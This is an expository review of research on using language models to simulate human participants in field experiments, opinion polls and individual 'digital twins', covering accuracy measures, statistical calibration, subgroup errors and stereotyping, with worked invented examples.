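Survey experiments record what people say after reading something, while field experiments change people's actual circumstances, such as their access to job training, and record what they do. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI models on 276 field-experiment papers published in leading economics journals from 2000 to 2024.

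Claude 3 Opus (2024) read each paper and extracted a description of the experiment and a list of its conclusions. It then wrote two false versions of each conclusion. For example, if the experiment found that housing vouchers reduced employment, one false version was that they increased it and the other was that there was no relationship. The forecasting model read the description and picked one of the three versions, and the researchers repeated each question 20 times. They checked Claude's work by hand and discarded 377 conclusions that made no sense or did not appear in the papers, which left 1,261.

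| Model | Answering at once | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 61% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 75% | 78% |

The model's 78% is well above the 33% expected from random guessing among three options, but simple strategies also beat chance. Economics journals mostly publish experiments that found an effect, so a guesser who knew this could rule out "no relationship" in most cases and be right nearly half the time. The direction of many effects is also easy to guess, such as whether job training raises income. The wording may have helped the model too, since the true conclusion came from a paper and Claude made the false ones by altering it. One useful test would be to show the model the three conclusions without the description of the experiment and count how often it still chose correctly. Another would be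 to put the same questions to economists.

The questions were also only about the direction of effects. The researchers removed precise figures from the conclusions, so that "job training increases income by 30%" became "job training increases income". The 78% is therefore no evidence of whether GPT-4o would overestimate the size of effects in the field, as GPT-4 did in surveys.

GPT-4o was more accurate on papers published in 2024 than on those from any other year, although its training data ended in October 2023. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that memorisation was not a serious problem. Their check is weaker than the *Nature* study's, which counted a result as unseen only if nobody had posted it publicly. Economists usually circulate a paper for years before a journal publishes it, so many of the 2024 results were probably online well before the cutoff.

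The framework was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%, so asking the same question again does little to show whether an answer is reliable. If the model gave the same wrong answer each time in that 18%, then its consistent forecasts were right in about 71 of 89 cases, or 80%, which is barely better than the overall average.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to complex social issues, especially ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. They base this on a regression that uses Claude's labels for each conclusion's topic and tone to predict how often the model got it right. No topic made a significant difference by itself, but in some versions the combination of topic and tone did. For instance, GPT-4 Turbo did better on positive-sounding conclusions about ethnicity than on negative-sounding ones. A model with this pattern would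 tend to miss a finding that employers discriminated against minority applicants.

For ethical dilemmas, the coefficient has the opposite sign, which implies that the models did worse on conclusions that sounded positive. The paper instead describes the bias as a tendency to avoid negative conclusions, which does not fit its numbers.

Topic and tone explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy for GPT-4o with a chain of thought, the version that scored 78%, and the regression as a whole was not statistically significant. They explained at most 8% for any version. The regression also left out 306 conclusions that Claude's content filter prevented it from labelling, which are likely to include some of the most sensitive ones. Most of the failures here therefore remain unexplained, although social issues may well be hard for the models, as Cui and colleagues found in their replications.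 Someone planning a new field experiment cannot use its topic to tell whether it belongs with the 71% or the 18%.

### Does past agreement validate a new simulation?

Researchers who rely on simulated participants often argue that because a model matched people in earlier experiments, it can stand in for them in the next one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "validate-then-simulate" and argues that it cannot support a confirmatory study, meaning one that tests a hypothesis and reports the result as established.

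Their objection concerns systematic error. In an ordinary experiment, chance produces most of the uncertainty, and a larger sample reduces it by a known amount. But adding simulated participants doesn't reduce a model's systematic error in a new setting. If the true effect is 3 points and the model is biased towards 6, a hundred thousand simulated answers will produce a very precise estimate of 6. Researchers can't detect the mistake from those answers alone, and agreement in earlier experiments doesn't guarantee that the new one is free of it. The false alarms in the replications by Cui and colleagues show how serious such errors can be.

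Hullman and colleagues also find that researchers accept very different kinds of evidence as validation. Some check whether the model's effects have the right direction, and others check whether human judges can tell its answers from real ones. Some compare its choices with economic theory, which is an odd test when the model is meant to stand in for people who depart from that theory. For example, James Brand, Ayelet Israeli and Donald Ngwe found in 2023 that GPT's simulated customers bought less as prices rose, as economists would predict. The demand curves did not fall steadily, but the three researchers considered that promising too, because it left room to discover something new about customers. Comparing a simulation with theory is a weak test if both agreement and disagreement count in its favor.

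A good track record is still useful despite this argument. If a new experiment closely resembles the 70 in the *Nature* archive, the errors on those 70 are a reasonable guide to the likely error on the new one. But it is hard to decide what counts as similar. The archive contains text-based surveys of Americans, and the correlation had already dropped when the researchers moved to megastudies. A company that wants to predict how Indonesian shoppers will react to a new payment screen has no comparable record. Researchers also tend to run experiments when they are unsure of the answer, and the model's past record may help least in those cases.

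In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on responses from 210 past experiments and got better simulations of studies that were not in the training data. Hullman and colleagues argue that fine-tuning, like some other repairs, may reduce error but doesn't guarantee how much remains in the experiment being simulated.

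They do not object to using simulations for exploration. A researcher can simulate several designs, notice that one confuses the simulated participants, pick the most promising and then run it on people. A wrong forecast at that stage wastes some money or leads the researcher to miss a good idea, but it is not published as a fact about human behaviour. Ashokkumar and colleagues likewise conclude that models can augment experiments, which is a more modest claim than saying models can replace them.

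### Correcting the model with a smaller human sample

Another reply to the objection is to run the new experiment on some real people and use their answers to correct the model. Hullman and colleagues favour this approach, statistical calibration, for confirmatory work. Simply adding simulated answers to the human ones would be unsound. *Can language models boost the power of randomized experiments without statistical bias?* (2025) warns that using predictions directly in an estimate can bias it, because the model may rely on spurious correlations and its accuracy is not guaranteed.

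The correction requires answers from real participants, the model's predictions for those same participants, and its predictions for a much larger group from the same population. In the invented example below, 400 people take part in the experiment on the tax message, half in each condition.

| Average support for the tax | Message | Neutral text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions for 10,000 people | 60 | 50 | 10 |
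| Model's predictions for the 400 participants | 61 | 50 | 11 |
| The 400 participants' real answers | 48 | 42 | 6 |
| Model's error (real minus predicted) | −13 | −8 | −5 |
| Corrected estimate (first row plus error) | 47 | 42 | 5 |

The estimated effect would be 10 points using the model's predictions alone and 6 points using the participants' data alone. To correct the predictions, the researcher measures their average error among the participants and adds it to the predictions for the larger group. In the message condition, this lowers the average prediction from 60 to 47.

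The model predicted an average of 61 for the message group but 60 for the wider population, which suggests that the group, by chance, contained slightly more people inclined to support the tax. Subtracting that extra point reduces the estimated effect from 6 points to 5. The neutral group needs no adjustment because both predictions are 50.

If the model exaggerates, a 1-point gap between its predictions may correspond to only half a point in reality. Researchers therefore usually give the predictions a weight, λ:

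corrected average = participants' average − λ × (model's average for participants − model's average for the larger group)

When λ is 1, this is the calculation in the table. When λ is 0.5, the message group's average becomes 47.5 and the effect becomes 5.5 points. When λ is 0, the model isn't used, and the result is the ordinary experimental one.

If the participants are a random sample of the larger group, the two model averages in the brackets will be equal on average, however bad the model is, because its errors appear in both and cancel. For any weight fixed in advance, a poor model can add noise to the estimate but cannot make it systematically too high or too low. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026) develops estimators with this property for randomised experiments, and treats the predictions only as extra measurements alongside human answers. CALM,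 the method in the 2025 paper on bias, extends the idea to effects that differ between kinds of people.

How much the model helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its predictions and individual people's answers within a condition. With the best weight and a very large simulated group, the variance of the estimate falls to (1 − ρ²) times what it would be with the participants alone. For message E in the earlier example, which needed 392 people per group, the numbers would be:

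- 357 people if ρ is 0.3
- 294 people if ρ is 0.5
- 109 people if ρ is 0.85

The *Nature* study is not a good reason to expect a saving as large as the last figure. The 0.85 in its 2024 version is a correlation between average effects across many experiments. The correction depends on predicting which participants will give high or low answers, and individuals are much harder to predict than averages. Hullman and colleagues therefore expect that the gains may be modest where behaviour varies a lot from person to person. A saving of 10% is still worthwhile in a large experiment, since the predictions are cheap.

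The guarantee also requires the participants and the simulated people to represent the same population. If the 400 participants are students and the 10,000 simulated people represent all adults, the two model averages will differ for reasons other than chance. The correction will then adjust for the difference between students and adults only as accurately as the model predicts it, and the model's errors will no longer cancel.

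Calibration requires human data, so it cannot help researchers who use simulation because they cannot collect any. Hullman and colleagues list proposals to simulate elites and small minorities who rarely answer surveys, people in the past, and participants in experiments that would be unethical to run, such as a harsher version of the Stanford prison study. Without some answers from these people, researchers cannot measure the model's error and must rely on its record with other people in other experiments.

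## Simulated survey respondents

Fewer people answer surveys than used to, and reaching those who will is slow and expensive. Some pollsters and market researchers have therefore tried using a language model instead. They describe a person to the model, have it fill in the questionnaire as that person, and repeat this with many descriptions. They then count the answers as if they came from a poll. Researchers often call a group of these simulated respondents a silicon sample.

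### From a list of traits to a poll result

Simulated respondents are usually based on real people. In the procedure outlined by Sawtooth Software, which makes survey tools, the researcher takes data from a human sample, often one collected for another study, and writes a prompt template with blanks. A program fills in the blanks with each person's data to create a persona, such as a 52-year-old white woman in Ohio who has a college degree and leans Republican. The model then answers the new questions as that persona.

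A researcher without individual records can instead draw the traits at random from a group's known make-up. *AI-generated survey data*, an online summary of the research, reports that this method came close to the real 2020 presidential vote in a large academic survey, and needed about 200 simulated respondents to give stable estimates. Stable estimates are consistent across repeated runs but not necessarily accurate.

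The idea of simulating survey respondents with a language model comes from a 2023 paper by Lisa Argyle and colleagues. They gave GPT-3 (2020) profiles of real participants in the American National Election Studies and asked how each would vote for president. Across three elections, the simulated votes had tetrachoric correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the real ones. Tetrachoric correlations estimate how closely the leanings behind two yes-or-no answers are related, and they tend to be higher than ordinary correlations. If voters were evenly divided, correlations of this size would mean that GPT-3 predicted 86% to 89% of votes correctly. A presidential vote is also easy to predict when the profile includes the person's party, because most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate.

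Argyle and colleagues wanted accurate totals for groups. The companion summary *Synthetic respondents* distinguishes that goal from predicting one particular person's answers, for which researchers build digital twins from long individual records.

### The Pew test and the problem of correct totals

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published its own test, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026). It compared surveys of digital twins with high-quality polls and concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, adds that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

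Both patterns can arise when a model treats a person's traits as if they settled the answer. In this invented example, half the population are Democrats and half are Republicans:

| Support for a policy | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Simulated respondents | 95% | 15% | 55% |

The simulated total is exactly right because two 25-point errors in opposite directions cancel out. A campaign that looked only at the total would trust the simulation, and might then ignore Republicans even though 40% of them agree with it.

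Within each party, the simulated answers vary less than real people's (they are under-dispersed). Guessing a person's view from their party would be correct 65% of the time with real people and 90% of the time with simulated ones. The spread of answers across the whole sample would not reveal this problem, because a 55–45 split has the same spread regardless of who is on each side.

When respondents give ratings from 0 to 100, under-dispersion also makes results look too precise, because pollsters calculate the margin of error from the spread of the answers. If 1,000 people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin is about 1.5 points. If the simulated ratings have half that spread, the calculated margin is under 0.8 points, even though the simulated average may be off by 10 points.

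*Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) proposes a check that needs no human data. The opinion a model gives for the average person should be a weighted average of the opinions it gives for the groups. If the model in the example put the average American at 70%, at least one of its figures would be wrong. The simulation in the table passes this check, since 55% is halfway between 15% and 95%. The check can only detect answers that are inconsistent with each other, so it would miss a model that is consistently wrong about both parties.

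### Errors for Republicans and Democrats

Real data show the same cancellation. In a draft paper, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had about 30 models answer 30 policy questions as if they were the participants in a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 Americans. The table gives the median error over the 30 questions, in percentage points, for four of the models.

| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
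|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (2023) | 8.9 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash had one of the four lowest errors for the whole population but one of the three highest for the party groups, so a model chosen for its accuracy on the whole population can be among the worst for studying Democrats and Republicans separately. Every model had a larger error for Republicans than for Democrats, so Pew's finding about Republicans is unlikely to result from one model or one set of profiles.

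Shor and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on party stereotypes and much less on a person's other traits. Earlier research they review found that models lean liberal and best predict the opinions of educated, liberal white men. That could explain why the models predict Republicans least accurately.

The draft also argues that accuracy falls for rare groups, such as Black Republicans, but its own figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo are less clear. The median error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 29 for white Republicans, so rarity made no visible difference among Republicans. Among Democrats, the median error was 16 points for Black people and 9 for white people. Most of the Black participants were Democrats, so this gap fits Pew's result for Black adults better than it fits the rarity explanation.

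Many academics use surveys to study how opinions relate to people's traits, and accurate totals are of little help for this. In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to answer as participants in the American National Election Studies and rate their feelings towards various groups. Its averages were close to the real ones. They then ran regressions, which estimate how much each trait matters when the others stay the same, and 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) examined how opinions go together, such as whether people who favour gun control also favour higher taxes. They compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes and concluded that the simulated respondents distort these relationships.

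### Rare answers and unfamiliar questions

Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, has tested simulated samples since 2025. In its first test, the best model's totals for common political questions came within 4 points, while subgroup errors averaged about 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest groups (Morris and Leff, 2026, *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*). Verasight has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated samples, and Pew also has a stake in human polling, but Verasight's subgroup results resemble those of Shor and colleagues, who do not sell surveys.

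Accuracy depended heavily on the model. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes errors of 4 to 23 points on Donald Trump's approval rating and on which party people would vote for in Congress. GPT-4o-mini (2024) did best in Verasight's test, ahead of the newer and generally more capable o3 and GPT-5 (both 2025). In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Morris, Leff and Enns then had GPT-5 use chain-of-thought reasoning and added each person's voting record and one of their attitudes to the profile, but this did not reliably improve accuracy.

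Simulated samples did worse on questions that pollsters rarely ask. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports an error of about 4 points for Trump's approval but up to 12.8 points for less familiar questions. This is probably because the training text contains many polls on Trump, so a model can give a plausible total without predicting individual respondents' answers. Approval ratings are therefore a poor way to demonstrate a simulated sample, since clients usually want to ask something new.

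Uncommon answers tend to disappear from simulated surveys. In December 2025, Verasight collected questions from pollsters and market researchers and put them to 2,000 adults. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* found that some options were chosen by more than 5% of people but under 1% of simulated respondents. Such a survey could miss a small brand with loyal customers. In the first test, simulated respondents also almost never answered "don't know", while about 3% of people did. This hardly matters for a question about Trump, but for one about an obscure zoning rule, the share of people with no opinion may be the most useful result.

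### The same facts in a different order

Shor and colleagues also tested whether the order of the facts in a profile changes the result. They shuffled the facts in each of 200 profiles 100 times and had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer the 30 policy questions after each shuffle. Support for restricting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life ranged from 21% to 41% across the shuffles. The gap between the highest and lowest result was at least 6 points on every question and at least 10 points on 13 of them.

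These gaps are between the two most extreme results out of 100. The standard deviation across orders was about 2 points on a typical question, so two orders picked at random would differ by about 2 points on average. On a question like the one on abortion, where the standard deviation was 4, they would differ by about 4.5. Some of this variation may be ordinary randomness in the model's answers, which the researchers could measure by repeating a single order 100 times.

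The extremes still matter because a researcher could try several templates, keep the one that gives the expected answer, and move a result by 10 points without changing any facts in the prompt. As a simple precaution, researchers can shuffle the facts for each simulated respondent and report how much the total varies.

### Question wording

Real respondents' answers also vary with the wording of a question. Americans are much more likely to say that the government spends too little on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare". The two descriptions cover much the same programmes, so this resembles the framing effects that Tversky and Kahneman found with gambles. A good simulated sample would reproduce such effects, and pollsters could use it to find badly worded questions before a survey starts.

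Models react to almost any change in a prompt, so a reaction to new wording doesn't show that they share the human bias. According to Shor and colleagues, Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) designed a test that deals with this problem. They wrote pairs of questions in which one version has a change known to sway people, and other versions with typos or scrambled letters, which people generally ignore. A model that resembles people should shift its answers after the first kind of change but not the second. They also measured the model's confidence, because people who are sure of their opinion are harder to sway.

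Shuffling the order of the details in a profile is a control of the same kind. A person's opinion cannot depend on whether a researcher lists their age before their religion, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers were affected by something that has no human equivalent.

The order of the answer options can also distort models' answers. A 2023 study by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, which Shor and colleagues review, found that models favoured options labelled "A". Randomising the order removed this preference, but the answers then became close to uniformly random. For example, if a model picks the first of two options 70% of the time whatever it says, support will be 70% when "support" is option A and 30% when "oppose" is option A. Averaging over both orders gives 50% for any question. People also favour certain positions in a list, but their answers still depend on the question.

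A more recent model, gpt-oss-120B (2025), instead reacted too little to wording. In the tests by Bose described earlier, it showed almost no framing effect unless the prompt named the experiment, so a pollster relying on it would have concluded that the wording hardly mattered. Stronger models may do better, but for now pollsters who want to know whether wording will change the answers should test both versions on real people.

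### Evidence in favour of simulated samples

Critics usually judge a simulated sample against one human survey, which has its own errors. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* describes a comparison of several online survey platforms. Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics led the comparison with Ben Warner, who works both there and at Electric Twin, a company that sells simulated audiences. The platforms used the same questionnaire and quotas, but their estimates of voting differed by 10 to 20 points. The simulated answers had similar averages to real respondents' answers.

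Error in the human panel can make a simulation look worse than it is. Suppose the simulation typically differs from the panel by 10 points, and the panel is typically 5 points from the truth. If the two errors are unrelated, the simulation's own error is √(10² − 5²), or about 8.7 points. This correction is modest, and it cannot account for a 33-point error for Republicans in a survey that included about 4,800 of them.

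The best evidence for simulated respondents comes from consumer research. *Opportunities Risks LLM Survey Research* notes that simulated estimates of what people would pay have matched human averages for well-known types of product, although few companies have adopted the method. In October 2025, the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs published a larger test, using 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated how likely they were to buy a proposed personal-care product. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the simulated consumers reached about 90% of human reliability.

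Reliability is how closely a survey's results would match those of a repeat of the same survey. For example, if two human panels' average ratings had a correlation of 0.80, a simulation that reached 90% of that reliability would have a correlation of 0.72 with a human panel. This standard is fairer than perfect agreement, which even another group of people would not achieve. It also suits a company choosing among product ideas, which only needs the simulated ratings to rise and fall with the human ones. However, the study covers only one category of familiar products. Toothpaste is also less divisive than abortion, so party stereotypes have less chance to distort the answers.

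### Saying and buying

The 90% figure is about stated intent. The human ratings were answers to hypothetical questions, so even a perfect score would mean that the simulation predicted what people say they will buy. In this invented example, the two differ:

| | Say they would buy it | Buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Toothpaste A | 60% | 12% |
| Toothpaste B | 45% | 20% |

A company would choose toothpaste A whether it relied on the survey or on a simulation that reproduced the survey exactly. If everyone's intentions were too high by the same proportion, the company could scale them down. But if the proportion differs between products, the ranking can change.

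People's survey answers can differ from their purchases for ordinary reasons. Respondents can say yes without spending any money, and surveys usually show the product without its rivals. In a shop, people see the price next to a cheaper brand and often reach for what they bought last time. Impatience can also keep people from doing what they intended. Someone may sincerely plan to buy the healthier product next month but pick the tastier one at the shelf, like the person in the earlier example who would wait for the larger payment only when both were far off. A simulation trained or scored on intentions will miss this kind of irrationality.

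To test whether simulated consumers predict purchases, a company would need to record their ratings before a launch and compare them with sales afterwards. The products would have to be new, so that the model could not have been trained on reports of their success, and include some that the company expected to fail.

Elections allow a test of this kind because officials count the votes people cast. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated surveys with polling averages from the same day in 14 races. The root mean squared error in the margin between the two main parties was 8.3 points for the simulations and 6.4 for the polls. With only 14 races, luck could account for much of the difference. Neither method was accurate enough to predict the winner of a race decided by three or four points.

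## Copies of individual people built from their own answers

Someone trying to influence a particular person needs a prediction about that person, and a simulated poll is little help, even if its totals are accurate. The most direct way to get such a prediction from a language model is to build a digital twin, a simulated respondent based on one real person's earlier answers. The researcher puts those answers in the prompt, adds a new question, and tells the model to answer as that person would.

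### What 85% is a percentage of

The best-known figure for digital twins, 85%, comes from a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park of Stanford University and colleagues. An AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each about their lives and their views on social issues. GPT-4o (2024) then used each transcript to answer the General Social Survey as that person.

*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) explains that the simulations reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. The simulations therefore got less than 85% of the answers right, because people changed some of their own answers the second time.

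The November 2026 revision of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) gives the underlying numbers for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), on 150 survey questions. The last column of the table divides each figure by 79.5%, the share of answers that people repeated.

| Source of the predictions | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
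|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting that everyone will give the most common answer scores 75% on the relative scale without using any information about the individual, so a score of 85% is a modest improvement.

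The interviews improved predictions by 9 percentage points over demographics. Some of the gain came from answers that the transcripts stated or implied. The researchers removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Such inferences are useful to anyone with a detailed file on a person, but making them is a different task from predicting how the person will react to something new.

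### New studies with the same people

The Columbia mega-study tested that harder task. Its twins come from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of answers from over 2,000 Americans. Each person spent about 2.4 hours answering more than 500 questions in four rounds. The questions covered personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money, classic bias experiments and willingness to buy products at various prices.

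*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the mega-study paper, reports 19 new preregistered studies to which these people were invited. In all, 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news story or apply for a job. The participants' twins, which ran on GPT-4.1 (April 2025), answered the same questions under the same experimental conditions.

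The researchers measured accuracy as 1 − (gap between the person's answer and the twin's answer / range of the scale). If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is 1, the range is 6 and the accuracy is 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome.

| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
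|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

When people in the original dataset answered the same questions twice, they matched their own answers with an accuracy of about 0.82. This is only a rough ceiling for the model, which was tested on different questions. The model's accuracy of 0.748 with a person's full record looks respectable, at over 60% of the way from random answers to that ceiling, but it got 55% of the way with no information about the person. On a seven-point scale, the full record brought the average guess less than a tenth of a point closer to the person's actual answer. Its advantage over demographics alone was not statistically significant.

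The full record increased the correlation more, from 0.145 to 0.197. Even so, a correlation of 0.197 means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. Park's team originally reported much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues point out that the team calculated them across questions for each person. A model can score well on that measure by predicting which statements most people agree with, even if it can't distinguish one person from another.

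### What each measure is worth to a persuader

In this made-up example, a salesperson has two forecasts of how interested four people are in an offer, from 1 to 7.

| | Ann | Bo | Cy | Di | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real interest | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | | |
| Forecast near the average | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Forecast too low for everyone | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 1 |

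The forecast near the average is never off by more than 2 points, because few people are far from the middle, but it doesn't show who is keener than whom. A salesperson who relied on it and had time for one call would phone Bo or Cy and miss Di. The low forecast correctly picks out Di, but it makes her seem only mildly interested, so the salesperson might decide that nobody is worth calling. Correlation matters for choosing whom to approach, and accuracy matters for judging how keen a particular person is.

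Twins with the mega-study's average correlation would help only a little with targeting. Suppose a company wants to reach the 100 most interested of its 1,000 customers, and both real and predicted interest follow a bell curve. Choosing 100 customers at random would find about 10 of them, choosing by demographic simulation about 15, and choosing by twins built from 500 answers each about 17. An advertiser who pays almost nothing per message may still want the extra two, but a gain that small would hardly matter to a campaign volunteer who spends an evening on each voter.

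Neither measure shows a persuader how a particular message would change a person's answer. This individual treatment effect is hard even to check, because someone who has read one version of a message can no longer respond as if they had not. Some results are discouraging. In the mega-study, correlations were lower when different participants saw different versions of a question. After a prompt to consider the opposing view, the twins' attitudes moved less than people's did.

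HugAgent, developed by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, is a more direct test of whether models can predict changes of mind. According to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), models used interviews with 54 people to predict how those people would respond to new situations involving healthcare, public surveillance and housing. On healthcare, when GPT-4o predicted that someone's view would change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. But it correctly predicted whether a view would change only 49% of the time, so it would be little help in deciding whom to try to persuade.

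Companies are using AI twins of their customers. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a trial with about 330,000 customers in which offers personalised with the help of twins got higher response rates than the bank's usual messages. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the AI, so the twins may have contributed little to the improvement.

### Too little individuality and too much stereotype

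Peng and colleagues list five ways in which the twins distort the people they represent. The most basic is that twins of different people are too similar. The twins' answers varied less than the people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In one study, almost every twin answered that its person's father had only finished high school.

The twins' answers were also closer to what the model answered with little or no information about a person than to what that person answered. On average, a twin's answer was 0.252 of the scale away from the person's answer, 0.175 away from the answer the model gave with no information about the person, and 0.132 away from the answer it gave from demographics alone.

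The researchers take this last figure as a sign of stereotyping, but it isn't strong evidence by itself, because two answers from the same model tend to be similar. Adding the rest of the record did change the answers, by an average of 13% of the scale, though part of that is random variation between runs. On average, the new answers were almost exactly as far from people's real answers as the old ones. A study of hidden fees and surcharges is better evidence of stereotyping. Liberal participants favoured regulating prices more than conservatives did, but their twins exaggerated the difference.

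The twins' answers also leaned the same way across unrelated studies. Compared with people's answers, they showed more trust in others, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, less aversion to hiring algorithms, and less concern that targeted advertising violates privacy. An advertiser who used the twins to predict how customers feel about being tracked across websites would underestimate how much customers mind.

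### Excess rationality

The twins were also much more accurate than their human counterparts on factual questions about fees, and much more likely to choose the answer that reflects good judgement with numbers. They more often answered that they considered what a platform would recommend next when choosing what to watch. The models that predicted people would maximise expected value when choosing between gambles similarly overestimated how rationally people decide.

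The prompt included an instruction to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases", and the record contained the person's own answers to 85 questions on cognitive ability and 48 from bias experiments. GPT-4.1 therefore had examples of each person's mistakes, but it still made too few similar ones.

One of the 19 studies tested the attraction effect. If a shop sells a cheap printer and a better, more expensive one, adding a third that is clearly worse than the expensive one but not clearly worse than the cheap one tends to make the expensive one more popular, although nothing about it has changed. The researchers wrote new product choices for 501 people. The people showed the effect, but their twins did not. However, the twins chose the option that the extra product was meant to favour far more often than people did overall, which may have left little room for the extra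 product to make a difference.

The twins did not show the compromise effect, a preference for the middle option. The human participants did not show it either, except for those who took longer over their choices. The paper also cites the twins' result as a sign of excess rationality, but it is poor evidence that they were more rational than people.

The twins reproduced some biases, mainly where the original experiment was well known. The clearest case is the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option applies if a person does nothing. Six hundred people and their twins answered an organ donation question worded exactly as in a famous 2003 experiment. They also chose between energy suppliers in a version of a less famous experiment, with the company names changed.

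| Did the default change choices? | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Organ donation, original wording | No clear effect | Large effect |
| Green energy, new company names | Clear effect | No clear effect |

When people were organ donors by default, 61% chose to remain donors, compared with 88% of twins. Peng and colleagues think the twins probably repeated a result from the model's training text. Published research had also found that asking people to think about accuracy made them more selective about sharing false headlines. In a misinformation study with new, entertaining headlines, the request had no reliable effect on people, but it made the twins more selective, as the published research would predict.

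Two experiments on defaults cannot establish the cause. The green-energy experiment had also been published, in a 2008 paper, and changing the company names disguises it only slightly. If the twins were repeating published results, an experiment's fame must matter as well as its presence in the training text. The paper's term for this distortion, "hyper-rationality", also doesn't quite suit twins that were more susceptible to one default than people were. It might be more accurate to say that they made the errors psychologists have written most about and missed errors that these particular people made.

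For someone hoping to exploit human error, this is worse than a uniform bias towards rationality, which they could correct for. Someone who relied on the twins would have used a default for organ donation, where it had almost no effect, and not for energy contracts, where it worked. In another study, people chose which articles to share mainly by how entertaining the headline was, and the source's trustworthiness made no difference. Trustworthiness did affect the twins' choices, and the headline affected them much less than it affected people's.

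### Whose answers the twins predicted best

Twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

Part of this gap may arise because some groups repeat their own answers less consistently, which makes them harder to predict. In the revised Stanford study, the accuracy of the simulations built from interviews and surveys differed by 2.7 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups and by 2.6 points between income groups. The gaps in people's own consistency were slightly larger, at 3.5 points for education and 3.9 points for income.

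Correlations were also higher for questions about personality, conflict, cooperation and people's dealings with technology than for political questions and those with a socially desirable answer, which the twins tended to give. Political campaigns that used twins would therefore be relying on them in one of the areas where they reflect differences between people least accurately.

### Would better models or better data help?

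In 2025, Peng and colleagues rebuilt the twins with four models released that year (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro) and with a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original dataset. None did significantly better than ordinary GPT-4.1, and Centaur did worse. They got their best result by using a setting that makes GPT-4.1's answers less random, which raised the correlation to 0.232.

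They also compared the twins with XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning program that can predict answers to a new question only after training on some people's answers to it. For each outcome, they trained it on some participants' answers and full records, then tested it on the remaining participants. It needed training data from about 180 participants to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy.

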